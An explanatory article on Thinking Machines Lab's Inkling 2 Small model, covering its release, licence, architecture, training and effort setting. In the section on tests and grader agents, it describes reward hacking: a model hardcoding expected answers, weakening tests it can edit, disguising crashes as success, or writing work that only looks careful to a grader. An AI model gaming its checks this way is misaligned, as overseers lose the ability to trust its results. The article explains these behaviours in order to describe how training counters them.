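# Inkling 2 Small: Thinking Machines Lab's second-generation open-weight model

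## What Inkling 2 Small is and how it was released

Inkling 2 Small is a large language model from Thinking Machines Lab, the American AI company led by Mira Murati. It reads text and images and writes text. The company launched it as a hosted service on 5 November 2026 and published the model files for anyone to download about a week later. According to the company's launch post, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active.

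Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. A language model handles text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. To write, it uses its parameters to compute how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Inkling 2 Small has a Mixture-of-Experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token. Its size is therefore given as two numbers, 594 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. The total determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model and strongly affects how many facts the model can store, while the active count determines how much calculation each token takes.

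Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token the model writes. By this estimate, Inkling 2 Small needs about 34 trillion operations to write a thousand tokens. The company's first model, Inkling, has 41 billion active parameters and needs about 82 trillion. Because this reduction is per token, a smaller model can lose the advantage if it reasons at greater length before answering.

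### The company and its fine-tuning business

Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI before founding Thinking Machines Lab. In *Inkling* (2026), the post that introduced the first model, the company describes its mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment". In practice, much of its work concerns customization. Before releasing any model of its own, it was already running Tinker, a hosted service where customers fine-tune and run models.

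Fine-tuning means training a model further on a user's own data or tasks. It changes the model's parameters, whereas a prompt instruction leaves them unchanged and works only while it is in the model's context. In a small demonstration in the Inkling post, staff asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e", a rule that prompting alone cannot reliably enforce. Inkling drafted a plan, wrote a test and a set of synthetic training examples, ran the training job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The altered model then wrote without the letter. Because the company chose this example for its own launch, it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show how often such jobs succeed.

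In that demonstration, Inkling worked as an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the commands it writes. The harness returns each command's output as text, which the model uses to generate its next step. The harness in the demonstration was OpenCode, a program for coding agents that comes up again in the history of Inkling 2 Small.

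In some fine-tuning, the user supplies good answers and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score the model's attempts, not example answers. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters toward the attempts that scored well. RL suits tasks that code can check, such as writing without the letter "e", or programming, where the grader can run the finished code against tests. Developers also use RL on a far larger scale when they first build a model, and Thinking Machines Lab credits a large RL run for part of Inkling 2 Small's improvement over the earlier models.

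### The Inkling family

Thinking Machines Lab released the first Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company had trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It said Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but was a good base to fine-tune. Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, accepted this assessment. He thought the model looked competitive with open-weight models from China and was glad to see a new American contender.

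Thinking Machines Lab previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, alongside Inkling and released the finished version on 30 July. Inkling-Small has about a quarter of Inkling's parameters, but the company reported comparable performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling-Small scored 31.6% and Inkling 29.7%. Inkling remained ahead in breadth of knowledge and factual accuracy. The smaller model performed this well partly because it began training later, on a revised mix of data and, for part of the training, with Inkling as its teacher model. During that part, Inkling-Small generated answers and Inkling scored them token by token.

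Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test conditions, including the harness, the available tools and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. If two developers run the same benchmark under different conditions, their scores may not be directly comparable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives this warning about its own coding comparison.

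Inkling 2 Small opened the second generation in November, and Inkling 2 Mini followed fifteen days later.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | Text, images, audio |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | Text, images, audio |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | Text, images |
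| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | Text, images |

Other sources sometimes give a different active parameter count for Inkling 2 Mini. Its middle layers run three times for every token, so the model does the computation of 5.4 billion parameters with 3.4 billion distinct ones. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running the model at home, lists the larger figure as active. The model needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. Inkling 2 Small is more than twenty times as large.

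The name "Small" is confusing at first, because Inkling 2 Small has more than twice the parameters of Inkling-Small and about 60% of those of the original Inkling. Junghwan Park's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post for Korean developers, reports that the company describes the model as one of a range of sizes and says it will release others soon. "Small" therefore refers to the model's place within the second generation, not its size relative to the first generation. The name also implies that the second generation will include a larger model. Inkling 2 Mini, the next one released, is smaller.

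### From Fledge-Alpha to open weights

During training, Thinking Machines Lab put early checkpoints of Inkling 2 Small (saved copies of its parameters) on OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha, so people used the model before they knew what it was. The company says it did this to test the model on real coding tasks. An unrelated name also helps in such a trial because users who don't know the maker can't judge the model by its brand, though the company doesn't give this as its reason.

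Inkling 2 Small launched publicly on 5 November, only on Tinker. Customers could chat with the model in Tinker's playground, send it requests from their own programs and fine-tune it, but they could not download the weights. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which gave the model a score of 31 on its Intelligence Index, therefore described it as proprietary at launch in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Customers who fine-tuned the model in those first days would be able to download their checkpoints only when Thinking Machines Lab released the weights.

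This was a change of practice, because the weights of both first-generation models were published on the day of their full release, as Park points out. The company said it intended to publish Inkling 2 Small's weights "next week", once outside testers had finished their safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully). The delay followed the staged release policy that Thinking Machines Lab had set out in July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company also planned to bring the model to other platforms in the following weeks, according to the software directory TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

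On 7 November Park found no weights on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. Murati announced the weights around 11 or 12 November. The launch was on a Thursday, so either date falls within the week the company had promised.

The files are on Hugging Face in the company's own repository, thinkingmachines/Inkling-2-Small. RigBase's hardware guide, *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, records that the company created the repository on 4 November, a day before the launch. Park could find nothing there three days later, so the company probably set up the page privately on 4 November and opened it to the public later.

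### What the licence permits

Inkling 2 Small is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Thinking Machines Lab released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute the material without paying a fee, including for commercial purposes. A company may fine-tune the model, keep the result private and sell access to it. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also grants the right to use any of the contributors' patents that the material necessarily involves, but a user who sues over patents in the material loses that right. The model comes without a warranty, and the developer cannot withdraw the licence from people who follow its terms.

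Apache 2.0 covers what the developer publishes but does not require it to publish everything. Willison quotes a passage in which Thinking Machines Lab described the first Inkling's training data only in broad terms, as publicly available material from the internet and data repositories, plus some third-party datasets. Someone who has a model's weights can run, test and alter it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch without the data and the full training recipe, so many people in the field prefer the term "open weights" to "open source" for such models.

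There was also some doubt about whether Apache 2.0 covered all the terms of the first Inkling. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a user objected that the model came with an acceptable-use policy listing forbidden uses, and that this policy applied to the weights as well as the hosted service. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict the purposes a model can be used for, so if the policy binds everyone who holds a copy, the weights are less free than the label suggests. Someone else read the terms the opposite way and offers a copy of the model under Apache 2.0, with no added restrictions on use or redistribution, in the repository *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*. Neither person speaks for the company, and a mirror's notice can't settle what the original terms were. RigBase lists the licence for Inkling 2 Small simply as Apache 2.0.

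### Running the downloaded model

The official download is about 393 gigabytes for 594 billion parameters, or a little over five bits per parameter. Storing every parameter in sixteen bits, the older practice, would take nearly 1,200 gigabytes. Thinking Machines Lab reduced the size by using NVFP4, a number format that stores most of the parameters in about four bits each, and it trained the model in that format from the start. The model is still far too large for the memory of an ordinary computer, which would also have to hold the text being processed.

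Still, enthusiasts had it running at home within two weeks. By 24 November, RigBase had collected 13 speed measurements. The fastest was 31.6 tokens per second, on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, with 512 gigabytes of memory. Four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, linked together, ran a slightly modified build of the official files at 30.2 tokens per second. Two Sparks reached 24.8 with a version that a user had compressed to about 199 gigabytes, roughly half the original size, by storing the experts' parameters in about 2.5 bits each.

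The Mac, too, ran a version that volunteers had recompressed and published. The volunteers didn't need Thinking Machines Lab's permission to make these copies, and none of the machines needs a connection to Tinker. The measurements cover only speed. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate, so benchmark scores for the official files may not apply to the recompressed versions.

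## How the model is built

Inkling 2 Small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It first looks up each token in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through 48 layers, a count Park took from the model card. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an expert step, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

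### Attention and the long context

In the attention step, the model computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token in view, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. In the sentence "The pump failed because its seal had cracked", attention at the word "its" can give "pump" a large weight, so the vector for "its" gains information about the pump.

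Comparing queries with keys ignores word order, so the model needs another source of information about position. Inkling 2 Small adds a term to each score based on the distance between the two tokens being compared. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models, lists this "relative-bias attention" among the features it supported when the weights came out. The first Inkling had a similar mechanism, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026).

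The model's context, which is the text it can take into account at once, can hold up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. This includes what the model has already written. Comparing each new token with a million earlier ones in all 48 layers would be slow, and the computer would have to store a million keys and values for every layer. Inkling 2 Small therefore mixes global attention layers, which compare each new token with the whole context, and local ones, which compare it only with a window of recent tokens.

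Park and RigBase both report this mix from the model card, but neither gives the proportions. vLLM counts 11 global and 55 local layers in the first-generation Inkling. For Inkling-Small, also first-generation, olka-fi gives a local window of 512 tokens in *Inkling Small MXFP4*, a compressed copy of the model. If Inkling 2 Small kept the same ratio and window, it would have 8 global and 40 local layers. At the end of a million-token context, each new token would need about 8 million comparisons, instead of 48 million if every layer were global. The memory for keys and values would shrink by about the same factor, because a local layer can discard everything older than its window. Information from further back would still reach the local layers indirectly, because the global layers mix it into the vectors of recent tokens.

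Measurements of the released model are consistent with this. According to RigBase, one user's build on four linked DGX Spark computers generated 24.5 tokens per second with an empty context and 21.7 with 128,000 tokens in it, a drop of about 11%. These figures don't measure how well the model uses such a long text.

### The router and the experts

After attention, the token's vector reaches the router, a small part of the layer that scores all 384 experts. The router holds one learned vector per expert, and the score measures how closely the token's vector matches it. The layer runs the eight experts with the highest scores and ignores the other 376. It then mixes the eight outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. In a common version of the calculation, the output y for a token vector x is

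y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₈))

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of the i-th chosen expert, sᵢ is its score and gᵢ is its weight. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them add up to one. If the router kept only two experts, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27. Developers vary these details, and the reported figures for Inkling 2 Small don't show which scoring function it uses.

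Training adjusts the experts and the router together, and nobody assigns each expert a subject. Despite the name, any division of labour that emerges may have more to do with kinds of words or patterns than with topics such as medicine or law. The router also chooses separately in each layer, so a token can pass through a different set of experts each time.

In the first-generation Inkling, each layer has 256 experts, of which the router picks six for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token. The router also scores the shared experts, and the higher they score, the less weight is left for the six it picks. vLLM describes this unusual feature as an "expert sink". Inkling-Small also uses six chosen and two shared experts. For Inkling 2 Small, Park's comparison lists eight experts out of 384 and no shared ones. A token still passes through eight experts per layer, but the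 router now appears to choose all of them.

### What sparsity saves

The model routes each token to 8 of 384 experts, or about 2.1%. The active share of all parameters is slightly higher, at about 2.9% (17 billion of 594 billion), because attention and some other parts process every token. The model is noticeably sparser than either first-generation model.

| Model | Active share | Operations per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
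|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 4.2% | 82 billion | 975 GB | 488 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 4.3% | 24 billion | 276 GB | 138 GB |
| Inkling 2 Small | 2.9% | 34 billion | 594 GB | 297 GB |

The operation counts assume two operations per active parameter. They leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with context length, so they are too low for long documents. A model that used all 594 billion parameters would need about 1.2 trillion operations per token, 35 times as many as Inkling 2 Small.

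The memory columns depend on the total instead. A computer can't load only the eight experts a token needs, because the router doesn't choose them until the token reaches the layer, and the next token may need others. If the router spread tokens evenly, a passage of 200 tokens would use more than 98% of the experts in every layer. Real routing is less even, but a server handling many users at once will still need nearly all of them. The experts also make up most of the model. According to FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, the experts that the router chooses among hold 251 billion of Inkling-Small's 276 billion parameters. The proportion in Inkling 2 Small is probably similar or higher, since it is sparser.

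Sparsity does help with another limit, how fast a computer can read its memory. To write each token, the computer has to read every parameter the model uses for that token. A DGX Spark reads about 273 GB per second, so four of them read about 1,090 GB. If they had to read all 393 GB of the official Inkling 2 Small files for each token, they would write fewer than three tokens per second. In the fastest test RigBase recorded, they wrote 30.2. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many requests together, because different requests use different experts and the server has to read more of the model. In the same test, 16 simultaneous requests produced 121 tokens per second in total, about four times the speed of a single request.

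### Number formats and hardware

Thinking Machines Lab supplies the weights in two formats, MXFP8 and NVFP4, which use about eight and four bits per parameter. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, too few for parameters that range from very small to fairly large. Both formats therefore divide the parameters into small blocks and store a scale for each block, a multiplier applied to all its values. According to the technical notes *MXFP4 / NVFP4*, MXFP8 uses blocks of 32 parameters and NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. With an eight-bit scale for each block, the average size is 8.25 or 4.5 bits per parameter, which is about 613 GB or 334 GB for all 594 billion parameters.

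The official NVFP4 download is larger still, at 393 GB, presumably because the company stores some parts of the model more precisely. In the first Inkling, it used NVFP4 only for the experts that the router chooses among and kept everything else at 16 bits. This takes little extra space, because the other parts are small, and it preserves precision in calculations that every token depends on. The copy of Inkling-Small by olka-fi is also larger than four bits per parameter would imply, at 163 GB instead of 138 GB, down from 532 GB at 16 bits.

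An H100, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, has 80 GB of memory. Five would hold the official Inkling 2 Small files with almost nothing to spare. A standard server with eight has 640 GB, which leaves about 247 GB for the context and intermediate results. The MXFP8 version would nearly fill the same server. Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. vLLM's *Inkling Small*, a guide to running the first-generation model, explains that vLLM expands four-bit weights to 16 bits during calculation on chips of the H100's generation. NVFP4 therefore saves memory on those chips but doesn't provide the faster four-bit arithmetic available on their successors. This probably applies to Inkling 2 Small too.

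Someone with less memory could keep the experts on a solid-state drive and load them as needed. But even at 4.5 bits, the experts chosen for one token take up nearly 7 GB, about as much as a fast drive can read in a second, so the model would generate roughly one token per second, or somewhat more if the computer kept frequently used experts in memory. Compressing the model further or linking several machines is much faster, but the context may have to be shorter. The user of the two-Spark build, which has 256 GB of memory, set the context limit at 524,000 tokens, about half the official maximum.

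### Attention residuals

After the weights came out, a researcher reported two more features in the design, attention residuals and canon layers. Attention residuals change how a layer uses the work of earlier layers. In an ordinary transformer, every attention or expert step adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the next step takes that total as its input. If o₀ is the token's initial vector and o₁ to oₙ are the outputs so far, the next input is

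h = o₀ + o₁ + … + oₙ

Every output counts equally, whether or not it is useful to the step that reads the sum. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (2026) points out that a transformer uses attention to adapt how it mixes information between tokens to the content of the text, but combines information between layers by fixed addition. The problem grows with depth, because a single early output can get lost among the other terms. With 48 layers of two steps each, the sum ends up with 97 terms.

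Attention residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted one, which *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out beside the ordinary version:

h = a₀o₀ + a₁o₁ + … + aₙoₙ

aᵢ = exp(q · norm(oᵢ)) / (exp(q · norm(o₀)) + … + exp(q · norm(oₙ)))

The vector q is a learned query that belongs to the step reading the sum, and it stays the same for every token. The function "norm" rescales each output so that a large one doesn't get a high weight just because of its size. The outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0, the step gives the first a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11. An ordinary transformer would give all three the same weight.

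This flexibility takes more memory because the model has to keep all the earlier outputs instead of one running total. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a version that uses less memory, called block attention residuals. It groups the layers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block in the ordinary way, and applies the learned weights only to the block totals, the initial vector and the unfinished total of the current block. A 48-layer model with eight blocks would need to keep at most nine vectors per token instead of 97.

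Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, introduced the method and tested it on models of several sizes. The block version predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. In a larger test described by Raschka, a researcher and textbook author, Moonshot trained two models from scratch on about 1.4 trillion tokens, using its 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design with ordinary residuals in one and block attention residuals in the other. The model with block attention residuals matched or beat the other on the benchmarks Moonshot reported. This is good evidence for the method, because the models differed only in their residuals. However, Inkling 2 Small has about twelve times as many parameters, and the size of the benefit at that scale is less certain.

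Inkling 2 Small almost certainly uses attention residuals. vLLM lists them first in its summary of the work needed to run the model, in a 12 November announcement co-written with Thinking Machines Lab. The summary doesn't specify whether the model uses the full or the block version.

### Canon layers

Canon layers pass information between neighbouring tokens. Attention can do this too, but it is an expensive way to perform something as simple as copying the previous word's information forward. Allen-Zhu (2025), who named the layers after the musical canon, proposed adding a weighted sum of the current token's vector and those just before it. In the usual form the sum covers four tokens:

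output = xₜ + w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

Here xₜ is the vector of the current token, and the w's are learned weights. *Paper Summary #16* (2026) works through an example for one position in the vector, where the four tokens have the values 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The weights, in the same order, are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. The weighted sum is 0.60, and adding the current token's value of 1.00 gives 1.60.

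A canon layer gives each number in the vector its own four weights and doesn't mix it with the other numbers, so a vector of 4,096 numbers needs only 16,384 weights. A layer that also mixed the numbers would need about 67 million.

Allen-Zhu tested the idea on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one ability, because comparisons on ordinary text at the scale a university can afford, such as a model of 1.3 billion parameters, are often too noisy to show which design is better. In these tests canon layers roughly doubled reasoning depth, the number of linked steps a model could work through, but this doesn't imply a similar gain in everyday use. The follow-up paper *Physics of Language Models* (2026) extends the work to larger models. It reports that canon layers in all four recommended places add only 0.07–0.15% to a transformer's parameters and 2.1–3.3% to the time for a training step.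 It also notes that even fixed random weights brought large gains in the earlier work. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from connecting neighbouring tokens directly, rather than from learning exactly how to mix them.

The evidence that Inkling 2 Small contains canon layers is weaker than the evidence for attention residuals. The vLLM summary doesn't mention canon layers, and neither do Park's and RigBase's accounts of the model card. The omission from those two accounts is only weak evidence against canon layers, since they also leave out attention residuals.

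The first generation gives some reason to believe the claim. According to vLLM, every layer of Inkling has four short convolutions, which are weighted sums over four neighbouring tokens. *Residual Stream Duality* treats short convolutions and canon layers as filling the same role in a network. They differ mainly in placement. Forgather's *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)*, the documentation for a model-training toolkit, puts canon layers in four places: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward step (the expert step in a model like this one); and inside that step. Inkling applies its convolutions to the keys, the values, the attention output and the expert output, so the two schemes overlap only on the keys and values. Thinking Machines Lab may have moved the convolutions in the second generation, or the researcher may have used "canon layers" as a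 general name for the ones it already had.

It is also unclear how much each of these features contributes to Inkling 2 Small's results. In his notes on the first Inkling, Raschka asked for controlled tests of the short convolutions and the relative-position term, training the same model with and without each one. Moonshot ran this kind of test for attention residuals with its paired models, but on a different model design.

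### Images, and the loss of audio

An image has to be converted into a series of vectors before it can enter the layers alongside text. The first generation cut the image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels and used a small four-layer network to turn each one into a vector. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* calls this network a "hierarchical patch encoder", while Park describes the design as encoder-free. Both refer to the same design, in which the small network converts each square separately and the language model itself relates the squares to one another.

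Inkling 2 Small has a separate vision encoder with 292 million parameters, about 0.05% of the model. It derives from Perception Encoder, a family of vision models that Bolya and colleagues at Meta published in 2025 and trained to match pictures with their descriptions. Such an encoder compares the parts of an image with one another before the language model receives them, so the vector for a patch of blue can reflect whether it belongs to a sky or a shirt.

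The new encoder cuts an image into squares of 20 by 20 pixels, down from 40 by 40 in the first generation, and then merges each two-by-two group into one. An image of 800 by 800 pixels gives 1,600 squares, which become 400 vectors for the language model, the same number as before. If the company hasn't changed how it resizes images, the new model processes them in finer detail without using more of its context.

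Thinking Machines Lab reports better results on vision tasks but hasn't explained why it changed the design. The new encoder may be responsible for some of the improvement, but the company also changed the rest of the network and its training, so the scores alone don't show how much.

Both first-generation models also accept audio, which they convert into a separate type of token. The company recommends recordings of up to 20 minutes for Inkling and about two minutes for Inkling-Small. Inkling 2 Small does not accept audio. The launch post lists this as a limitation, and Park found that the Tinker documentation names only the two older models as accepting sound. The company gave no reason. Users can transcribe a recording with other software and give Inkling 2 Small the text, but a plain transcript loses the speaker's tone and any background sounds. Within the family, the first-generation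 models are still the better choice for tasks that depend on those.

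## How it was trained and how its reasoning effort is set

A model like Inkling 2 Small is trained in two main stages, pre-training and then reinforcement learning (RL) on scored tasks. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of material, and each error slightly adjusts its parameters. It gains most of its command of language and factual knowledge in this stage. Thinking Machines Lab attributes Inkling 2 Small's gains to improvements at every step, including "more efficient pre-training and a large, unified RL run".

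### Pre-training

Pre-training is more efficient when a model predicts text better with the same amount of computation, or equally well with less. The company didn't quantify the gain in its launch summary. Some of the saving comes from Inkling 2 Small's design, which uses fewer active parameters than the first Inkling. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as generating a token. At that rate, training on the 45 trillion tokens used for the first Inkling would take about 11 septillion operations (11 followed by 24 zeros) for Inkling and 4.6 septillion for Inkling 2 Small. Training in the four-bit NVFP4 format can save more time on chips with fast four-bit arithmetic.

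Better data and a better training recipe may account for the rest, as they partly did for Inkling-Small. The July post on the first Inkling describes parts of the original recipe. Thinking Machines Lab used the Muon optimizer for the large matrices and Adam for everything else. An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes. The lab also tied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, to the square of the learning rate. This kept the overall size of the parameters stable through long training. It is unclear how much of this carried over to the second generation.

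### The joint RL run

In one common form of RL, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so developers need many tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

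The first-generation models went through RL in stages. Inkling had two long runs, while Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling's scoring of its answers and then had two more weeks of RL on agentic coding. "Unified" suggests that Inkling 2 Small was trained on its different skills together in a single run. When a model learns skills one after another, it can lose some of an earlier skill because nothing in the later stage penalizes the decline. A joint run avoids this, but the developer has to balance very different tasks and rewards. On short factual questions, for example, the first Inkling's rewards discouraged it from answering unless it was likely to be right.

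The run reportedly produced more than 17 million rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in nine days on 2,048 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. That is about 442,000 GPU-hours, or 38 rollouts per GPU-hour. TrustList also reports that the company says the run used a context window of 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the finished model accepts.

At this rate, the cluster finished a rollout for every 94 seconds of GPU time. A typical rollout probably lasted much longer, because a GPU can work on many at once. If the average were an hour, each GPU would have had about 38 in progress at any moment. Some of that hour would be spent waiting, for example for a sandbox, the isolated computer environment where a coding agent runs its commands. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, lists sandbox startup time as one of the major overheads. Rollouts per GPU-hour therefore depend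 on the tasks and the surrounding software as well as the model, and a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the model learns more.

For the same reason, we can't conclude from the rollout counts that Inkling 2 Small had less RL than the first Inkling, which went through more than 30 million rollouts. A rollout can be a short answer to a maths question or hours of programming. At an average of 10,000 tokens, 17 million rollouts would contain 170 billion tokens, and at 100,000 they would contain 1.7 trillion. The difference in count may also matter less than it seems, because Inkling's scores on a set of reasoning tests it had not trained on rose log-linearly, with each doubling of the training adding about the same amount. Going from 17 million to 30 million is less than one doubling.

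Rollouts vary so much in length that if the system waited for every attempt in a batch before updating the model, one three-hour task would leave most of the GPUs idle. The first Inkling's RL was asynchronous, so rollouts and updates ran at the same time, and the second generation probably works the same way. LMSYS (2026) describes how Miles, an open-source RL program that supports the first Inkling, does this. A new rollout starts as soon as another finishes, and completed groups wait in a buffer until they are needed for training. But a long rollout may begin with one version of the weights and end several versions later, so some of its actions come from outdated weights. Miles therefore lets developers discard rollouts that have become too stale.

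### Long coding tasks and context compaction

Thinking Machines Lab used hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Many were apparently synthetic, since the lab also reports improving its pipeline for synthetic coding data. Even if there were only 200,000 tasks and every rollout in the run were a coding attempt, the model would have tried each task about 85 times on average, so the real figure is probably lower.

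The model was trained in several harnesses. Harnesses name their tools differently, and one may require a whole rewritten file while another requires only the changed lines. A model trained in only one can fail in another because it formats a command wrongly, even when its solution is sound. The company had already randomized the tools and their formats when training the first Inkling, to make that model less sensitive to any particular set.

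Training also covered several strategies for context compaction, which shortens the history of a task so that work can continue. Every file the agent reads and every error message it receives takes up context. If an agent has used 240,000 of its 256,000 tokens, the harness might replace the oldest 200,000 with a summary of 5,000, leaving 45,000 in use. Another approach is to delete only old command outputs.

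A summary can leave out something the agent needs later. If the user said at the start not to change the database and the summary omits that instruction, the agent may change the database because it no longer knows about the restriction. It may also repeat an approach that has already failed. When compaction happens inside the RL rollouts, such mistakes lower the final score. If the model writes the summaries itself, training then reinforces the ones that keep what the task requires. If the harness shortens the context instead, the model can still learn to work from an incomplete record, for instance by rereading a file before editing it.

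The finished model has a million-token limit, but its RL run used a window of 256,000 tokens and relied on compaction for longer tasks. Its ability to use a longer context directly would have to come from other parts of its training.

### Tests and grader agents

The simplest reward for coding is a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. They take little compute to run and are consistent, but they reward anything that passes. If a task asks for a function that converts dates between calendars and the tests try five dates, the model can pass by writing code that recognizes those five and returns stored answers. It might also weaken the tests if it can edit them, or hide an error so that a crash looks like success. Tests also miss more ordinary faults, such as duplicated code or damage to a feature that no test covers. They can also reject correct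 work, for example because it uses a function name that the task never specified.

When Thinking Machines Lab ran the first Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks done through typed commands, staff found that web search had contaminated a small number of its solutions. They scored those attempts as zero, though a test of the final result alone would have counted them as successes.

For many of Inkling 2 Small's tasks, the company therefore added an agent as a grader, which judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether the code passed. Besides reading the finished code, an agent can look through the commands the model ran, open other files in the project, or try the calendar function on a sixth date.

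The effect depends on how the two judgements are combined. Suppose the tests give 0 or 1 and the grader scores the approach between 0 and 1. A careful attempt that fails might get 0 from the tests and 0.9 from the grader, while a cheat that passes gets 1 and 0.1. Averaging the scores gives the careful attempt 0.45 and the cheat 0.55, so the cheat still scores higher. Multiplying them cuts the cheat's reward to 0.1 but gives the careful attempt 0. A careful attempt that passes scores highest under either method, but the choice affects what the model learns on tasks where it rarely produces one. The launch post's description of the coding training doesn't give the formula, the model that did the grading or the share of tasks that used the grader.

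A model grader makes mistakes. It may mark down an unusual but sound solution, or give too much credit to a confident explanation. The model being trained can then learn to produce work that only looks careful, for example by writing extra tests that could never fail. If the grader is a similar model, both may make the same mistakes about a programming library. Rare errors matter because RL repeats this process so many times. A grader that wrongly rewards a bad solution once in 10,000 attempts would do so 1,700 times in 17 million, and each time training would make the model slightly more likely to repeat what was rewarded.

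Thinking Machines Lab had encountered this problem when training the first Inkling to answer questions. One grader compared each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A model could raise its score by adding plausible facts, since some might match the checklist. The company added a second grader that searched the web to verify each factual claim and penalized those that failed the check, so adding facts could also lower the score.

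Tests and an approach grader can similarly catch each other's misses. The grader can spot code that passes the tests by returning stored answers, and the tests fail broken code however persuasive its explanation is. They are weakest on tidy code with a subtle bug that no test reaches, because both may approve it.

The company says Inkling 2 Small follows instructions better than Inkling, considers changes carefully and verifies its work without being asked. A grader that scores the model's approach would encourage those habits. Tests alone would also encourage them to some extent, since code the model has checked passes more often. Measuring the grader's contribution would require training a second model the same way without the grader.

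### How the effort setting works

Inkling 2 Small supports variable effort, which lets a user trade accuracy against time and cost. Thinking Machines Lab explained the mechanism in July, for the first Inkling. *Thinking effort*, a page of the company's developer documentation, defines the setting as a number from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0. The named presets are none (0.0), minimal (0.01), low (0.3), medium (0.6), high (0.9, the default) and xhigh (0.99).

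Before the conversation begins, the software states the effort level as a number in a system message, an instruction that normally comes from the developer rather than the user. The same weights handle every setting. The downloadable version of Inkling-Small also includes this message. In *Inkling-Small-mlx-2bit*, a compressed copy for Apple computers, ToPo-ToPo notes that the model's chat template always adds the message, with a default effort level of 0.9.

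Pre-training alone would not give a number like 0.3 this meaning. RL taught it by changing two things together from one sample to the next, the effort level in the system message and a charge for every token the model wrote. The company hasn't published the formula in its July post, but in the simplest version the reward would be

reward = score − price × tokens

with a high price when the message asks for low effort and a low price when it asks for high effort. Suppose that on some task a short attempt of 1,000 tokens succeeds 60% of the time, and a long one of 10,000 tokens succeeds 80% of the time. These are the average rewards at two invented prices:

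| Price per 1,000 tokens | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (low effort) | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.005 (high effort) | 0.595 | 0.75 |

The short attempt earns more reward when the length penalty is high, and the long one earns more when it is low. Only the effort message indicates which penalty applies, so over many rollouts the model learns to write briefly after a low number and at length after a high one.

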